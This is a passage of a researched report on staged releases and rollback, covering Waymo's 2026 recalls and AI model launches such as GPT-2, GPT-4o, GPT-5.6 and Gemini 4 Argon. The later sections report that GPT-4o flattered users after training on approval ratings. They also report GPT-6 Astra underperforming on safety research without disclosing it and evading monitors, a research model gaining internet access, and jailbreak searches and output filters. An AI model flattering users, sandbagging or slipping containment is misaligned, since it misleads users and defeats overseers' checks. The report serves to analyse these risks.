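| 18 May: seven cars in the Bay Area | Restrictions, new software from 16 June, freeway trips again from 25 June | From 1 October: eight incidents in about five weeks |
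| 1 October to 6 November: eight incidents | A software change on 6 November | 9 November: three cars |
| 9 November: three cars | No driverless freeway trips | |

The autumn dates come from the November recall documents, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) instead dates an entry by three cars on Highway 101 to 5 November. If this is the same event and the earlier date is correct, the cars entered before the software change, so their entry is not evidence that the change failed.

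The reports list no events between 25 June and 1 October. If none occurred, the June software would have passed a 14-week observation period, far longer than Amazon's waits of a few hours. The later incidents might be due to more freeway trips, different kinds of closure or another regression, but the published dates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Supervised freeway testing was the best chance to catch the fault. Safety drivers could have taken the cars past many closures, especially at night, when crews do much of their roadwork. But the failures may have been rare even in those tests. The first events in the July filing came five months after Waymo opened freeways to the public, so the cars must have handled most closures correctly or seldom met them.

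#### California's ban and the November recalls

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited the repeated entries into construction zones and an incident on Interstate 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both the deployment permit and the permit for driverless testing, the stage before public service. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

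Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Staging by road type limited the disruption because most of Waymo's service could continue on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other, also covered in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a software update as the remedy.

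Cars in a city pilot might encounter an officer directing traffic only after an accident or a power cut, so the pilot could easily run for weeks without usefully testing how they respond. Actors on a closed course could supply hundreds of examples in a few days. The actors would need to vary their gestures, clothing and position, because a car that responds correctly to one actor may still misinterpret a real officer.

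### Why rollback is weaker in a vehicle fleet

Rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the fault. In most of these cases, it did:

| Fault | Software affected | Would an earlier version have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | March 2022 to November 2024 | No |
| School buses | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | Yes, by Waymo's account of the fault |
| Flooded roads | March 2022 to April 2026 | No |
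| Freeway construction zones | March 2022 to May 2026 | No |

Even in the school bus case, Waymo wrote a fix instead of rolling back to the software from before August. It did not explain why in the filing. One drawback of rolling back is that it restores the old version's known defects. Suppose a release removes a fault that causes four crashes a month and introduces another that causes one. Rolling back would prevent one crash a month and bring back four. Engineers have to make this comparison quickly, often before they know how common the new fault is.

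Tesla used rollback successfully in October 2021. Version 10.3 of its test software caused false collision warnings and, in some cars, unexpected braking. Owners noticed within hours, and Tesla returned cars to the previous version before releasing a corrected one the next day. It later filed a recall for about 11,700 vehicles and knew of no crashes. The conditions were favourable because the fault was frequent and obvious, the earlier version didn't have it, and every car had a driver who could take over.

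A rare fault can cause harm before anyone considers a rollback. Cars with the school bus fault stayed on the road for eight weeks after the first known case, until the last car was updated. If one had hit a child in that time, restoring the old software could have prevented later collisions but not that one.

Cars in a fleet also share software faults. If 100 human drivers pass a confusing lane closure and each has a 1 percent chance of entering it by mistake, on average one will, and more than five almost never will. If 100 cars run the same software and there is a 1 percent chance that the software mishandles that closure, usually no car enters, but if one does, the other 99 may too. The average is the same, but the failures happen together, much as Waymo's did on 19 April and 18 May. For the same reason, 100 successful passes of one closure are little more evidence than a single pass,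 so a canary release needs many different closures and not just many cars.

Waymo's main substitute for rollback is to shrink the operating domain, as it did for floods and freeways. This can work within hours and without a safe earlier version, but the company must identify the dangerous conditions and be willing to give up some of its service. Before the school bus recall, authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient, and *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes its claim that the fixes had "meaningfully improved performance". A pause during school travel hours would have kept the car in the January incident off the road, since it passed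 the bus in Austin at about 7:55 on a Monday morning.

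## What the staged release of general-purpose AI models shows

Companies that make general-purpose AI models, which write text and code and handle many other tasks, also release them in steps. They usually run the models on their own servers, so they can update or withdraw one for everybody at once. A canary release goes to a representative sample of users, ideally a random one, but these companies usually extend access to a new model in order of trust, starting with their own staff, then outside testers, then approved customers and finally the public.

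The companies start with trusted users because they worry about misuse as well as malfunction. Engineers can count the errors that a failing web service returns, but a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network produces no such error. The log shows a completed request, and the damage appears later on somebody else's computers. Trusted users are less likely to cause such harm, so the company learns little from the early stages about how much misuse to expect later.

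| First users | What the company can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | How the model behaves in real work | How it treats people with other needs, such as a lonely teenager |
| Testers who attack the safeguards | Ways around the safeguards | How many people will try them, and any attacks the testers missed |
| Approved customers | Whether the model is useful and how often safeguards block legitimate work | How attackers will use it |
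| A random share of the public | Average differences from the old version | Rare misuse, and harm that users don't notice |

Hand-picking customers also means the company has no fair control group, because those customers differ from everyone else in ways that affect the results. A company that wants 20 early customers could approve 40 and choose 20 at random, so that it could at least compare them with the other 20 approved customers.

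### GPT-2 in 2019

The first well-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million, a decision it called an experiment. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. It gave selected research groups access to the larger versions before publishing them.

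Each public stage was therefore open to everyone but involved a different model. This approach works if the risks grow smoothly with size, so that a smaller version gives some indication of the next one's risks. One measurement suggested that they did. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated texts on a ten-point scale. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase in size raised the score much less than the one before. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason to publish the full model.

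OpenAI also reported that a detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's texts, which it considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. That finding is weak because anyone could run the published versions on their own computer, where OpenAI couldn't see the output. OpenAI had to look for signs of misuse in places such as online forums, where competent propagandists would have had no reason to reveal that they were using the model.

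Critics thought the caution did more harm than good. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results hard to reproduce. Others objected that outside researchers couldn't study the risks of a model they didn't have. The delay would also work only if nobody else built a similar model. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its version more than two months later.

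With hindsight, the critics were right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it didn't know this in February, and that a fairly harmless model was a good one to practise on. But the nine-month release can't show whether staging prevented any misuse, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything on the first day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

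OpenAI had a much clearer failure six years later, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

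The problem came from how OpenAI retrained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately, so the fault probably came from the combination, as it did in Waymo's school bus recall.

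The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good | No test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block | Mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
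| Live comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Measured approval and use, not honesty |

The live comparison, or A/B test, was close to a canary release with a control group. It failed because it measured nearly the same thing that the training had rewarded. If users approve of 70 percent of an honest model's answers and 73 percent of a flattering one's, the difference could easily be chance with 1,000 ratings for each model. With 100,000 it almost certainly isn't, and the engineers become very confident that the worse model is better. A larger canary makes this mistake worse, and so does a longer one, unless users eventually get tired of the flattery.

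OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the process. The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, although some of them were more concerned about tone and style. Despite their misgivings, OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

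The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

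This rollback was successful by the standards of vehicle fleets, where the earlier version often has the same fault. But the observation period came after everyone had received the update. Releasing it to 5 percent of users for a week first would have exposed far fewer people, and might have revealed the fault if someone had read the conversations as well as counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollback also could not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment with the model's encouragement, if anyone had.

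OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases for behaviour such as deception and unreliability, even when live comparisons look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It planned an optional early-access phase for users who want to give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

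In *2nd May 2025*, an entry on his programming blog, Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good outage post-mortem. The account is unusually candid about a decision the company got wrong, but it gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how large the test was or how strongly users preferred the new version.

### GPT-5.6: a preview for about 20 customers

By spring 2026, companies were restricting new models mainly because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in April, and that OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber through a tiered programme for vetted applicants.

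In June the US government became involved in staging releases. President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary review of the most advanced models, lasting up to 30 days before release. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

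The preview began on 26 June. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of which OpenAI named. They could use the model through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and through its API. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* confirms that ChatGPT users had no access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary. The Decoder doubted that such a review was voluntary, and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

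OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains why the company wanted some kind of phased release. Sol is the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

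The preview partly tested the safeguards. Automatic filters check Sol's output as it appears. If they detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and the system withholds the answer if that model judges it unacceptable. OpenAI wanted to know whether legitimate users could still get their work done, since a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

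A preview limited to a small group of trusted organisations is a good way to measure how often a model's safeguards wrongly block legitimate requests. If the safeguards block 2 percent of such requests and 20 organisations each send 1,000, engineers will have about 400 wrongly blocked requests to study. But if none of those organisations tries to misuse the model, the preview can't show how many attacks the safeguards would miss.

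OpenAI's evidence about attacks came mostly from deliberate testing rather than from customers' use of the preview. Before the preview, it ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards in many situations. The search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip. Outside experts also attacked the safeguards before and during the preview. This testing is probably better evidence about misuse than the conduct of 20 approved customers, though it covers only the attacks that the experts and the search program tried.

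Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* that OpenAI had received permission for a public release. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT, Codex and its API (iClarified, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna for General Availability*, 2026).

It's hard to tell how far the second step depended on the results of the first. OpenAI announced on the opening day that it expected a general release within weeks, without naming any finding that would postpone it. OpenAI also objected to the process, arguing that government control of access should not become the long-term default because such control keeps the best tools from developers, companies and defenders who need them.

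### Gemini 4 Argon: defenders first

Google also limited the release of Gemini 4 Argon, this time on its own initiative. On 30 September it said it would withhold the model from the public for now (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that the only users outside Google were members of its Fairwind Program, which had signed up more than 650 organisations since early September. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach".

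The programme is meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among those with priority. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed, in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, notes that Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had repaired it.

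Fairwind members and Google's own teams received a version without the safeguards against cyber misuse. That makes sense for defenders, because the safeguards would block many of their legitimate requests. But what they learned about the model's abilities doesn't show how well the public version's safeguards work, so Google had to test those separately. It said that internal and external testers had attacked the safeguards, and that it was still adjusting them in response to feedback from early testers.

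On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The restricted stage had again lasted 13 days. That is enough time for a security team to scan its most important programs and repair some of them, but many hospitals would need longer to test and install a repair on equipment that patients depend on. The most useful measure of whether the head start worked would be a published count of the flaws that Fairwind members repaired before 13 October.

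### Reviews between stages

A model can also cause harm before outside users get access, because staff use it for real work and developers run it during training. OpenAI's rules have gradually extended to these earlier stages. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* barred the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company had sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

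On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model as Critical, the higher threshold, for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-5.6 had become public less than two months earlier, but its trouble-free use could provide little evidence about Astra, which had crossed a threshold that GPT-5.6 had not.

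On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it is released. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place offline. Monitors automatically stop a job if the model still reaches the internet, and staff can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds.

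These reviews resemble the approvals in other safety-critical industries but rest on less settled evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that developers didn't plan. The review rule is only weeks old, so there is no record yet of a model failing a review.

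Staff use is a promising stage for finding malfunctions because real work is more varied than a test set. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it. Staff use should also help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers in a section on "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance. But the company still has to notice when the work is bad. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this gap, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially not shown.

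### What a company can take back

A company can withdraw a hosted model even after the public has begun to use it, because the model stays on the company's servers. In June 2026, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline days after their public release, to comply with a government order that barred foreign nationals from using them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of parameters that makes up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can keep and copy them. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also loses every safeguard that runs outside the model, including output filters and account reviews. Users can often train the model a little further to remove the refusals the developer built into it.

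Each step in GPT-2's release was therefore permanent, even though the steps were small. A company that intends to publish weights can learn more safely by first hosting the same model long enough to see how people use it, because it can no longer control access once the weights are public.

An advantage of published weights is that people who depend on a model can test a version and keep using it. ChatGPT users received the April 2025 update without choosing it. A hospital that built a tool on a hosted model would face the same risk of regressions with each update, unless the provider kept the old version available. Outside researchers can also examine published weights without the developer's permission.

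Even a hosted model can't be withdrawn completely. Switching it off doesn't erase an attack program it has already written or knowledge of the flaws it has revealed. Competitors can also reproduce much of what a hosted model does by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) lists resistance to distillation among Google's aims for Argon.

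### The case for gradual release, and the case against

The best argument for gradual release is that some faults only show up when many people use a model for their own purposes. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but users made the problem obvious over a weekend. OpenAI said it also learned from the episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Longer laboratory testing might have missed this too, because the testers didn't know what to look for. A small first stage lets a company learn such things while fewer people are at risk.

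This argument is much stronger for malfunctions than for misuse. If none of 650 organisations misused a model, the rule of three would put the rate of misuse among similar organisations below about 0.5 percent. But these organisations are vetted defenders, and the public is far larger. If one user in 100,000 tried to use a model for a serious attack, a service with 500 million users would have 5,000 such users.

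Successful attacks also don't occur at a steady rate, as the calculations for cars assume failures do. Attackers keep looking for a weakness, and one who finds it can share it with thousands of others the same day. A month without a successful attack may therefore mean only that nobody has found a weakness yet. OpenAI sensibly reproduces each new jailbreak and adds it to its tests, but it can do this only after somebody has found the jailbreak.

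Delaying a model's release protects people less when attackers can already get similar models. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Anthropic's Fable and found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. If he is right, keeping Fable offline mainly deprived defenders of a useful tool. The same problem had arisen in 2019 with the Brown researchers' copy of GPT-2. A head start helps most when a model is more capable than anything attackers can get, but outsiders usually can't check this while access is restricted.

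Restricted access is also unequal. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes Fairwind's members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. A small charity that maintains widely used free software may need the help more than a large bank does, but it is less likely to be included. When Google planned the wider release of Argon, it put paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan ahead of other consumers, with free users last. How much people pay is a poor guide to whether they can be trusted, and giving paying customers earlier access gives the company a commercial reason to call an exclusive launch a safety measure.

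Companies could make these stages more informative without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities. They could publish their admission criteria and the results that would stop a wider release, reserve places for independent researchers and small defenders, and pay skilled outsiders to attack the version the public will get. When they are ready to include ordinary users, they could admit the first ones at random instead of by subscription, which would give them a proper canary release and a control group at little extra cost.
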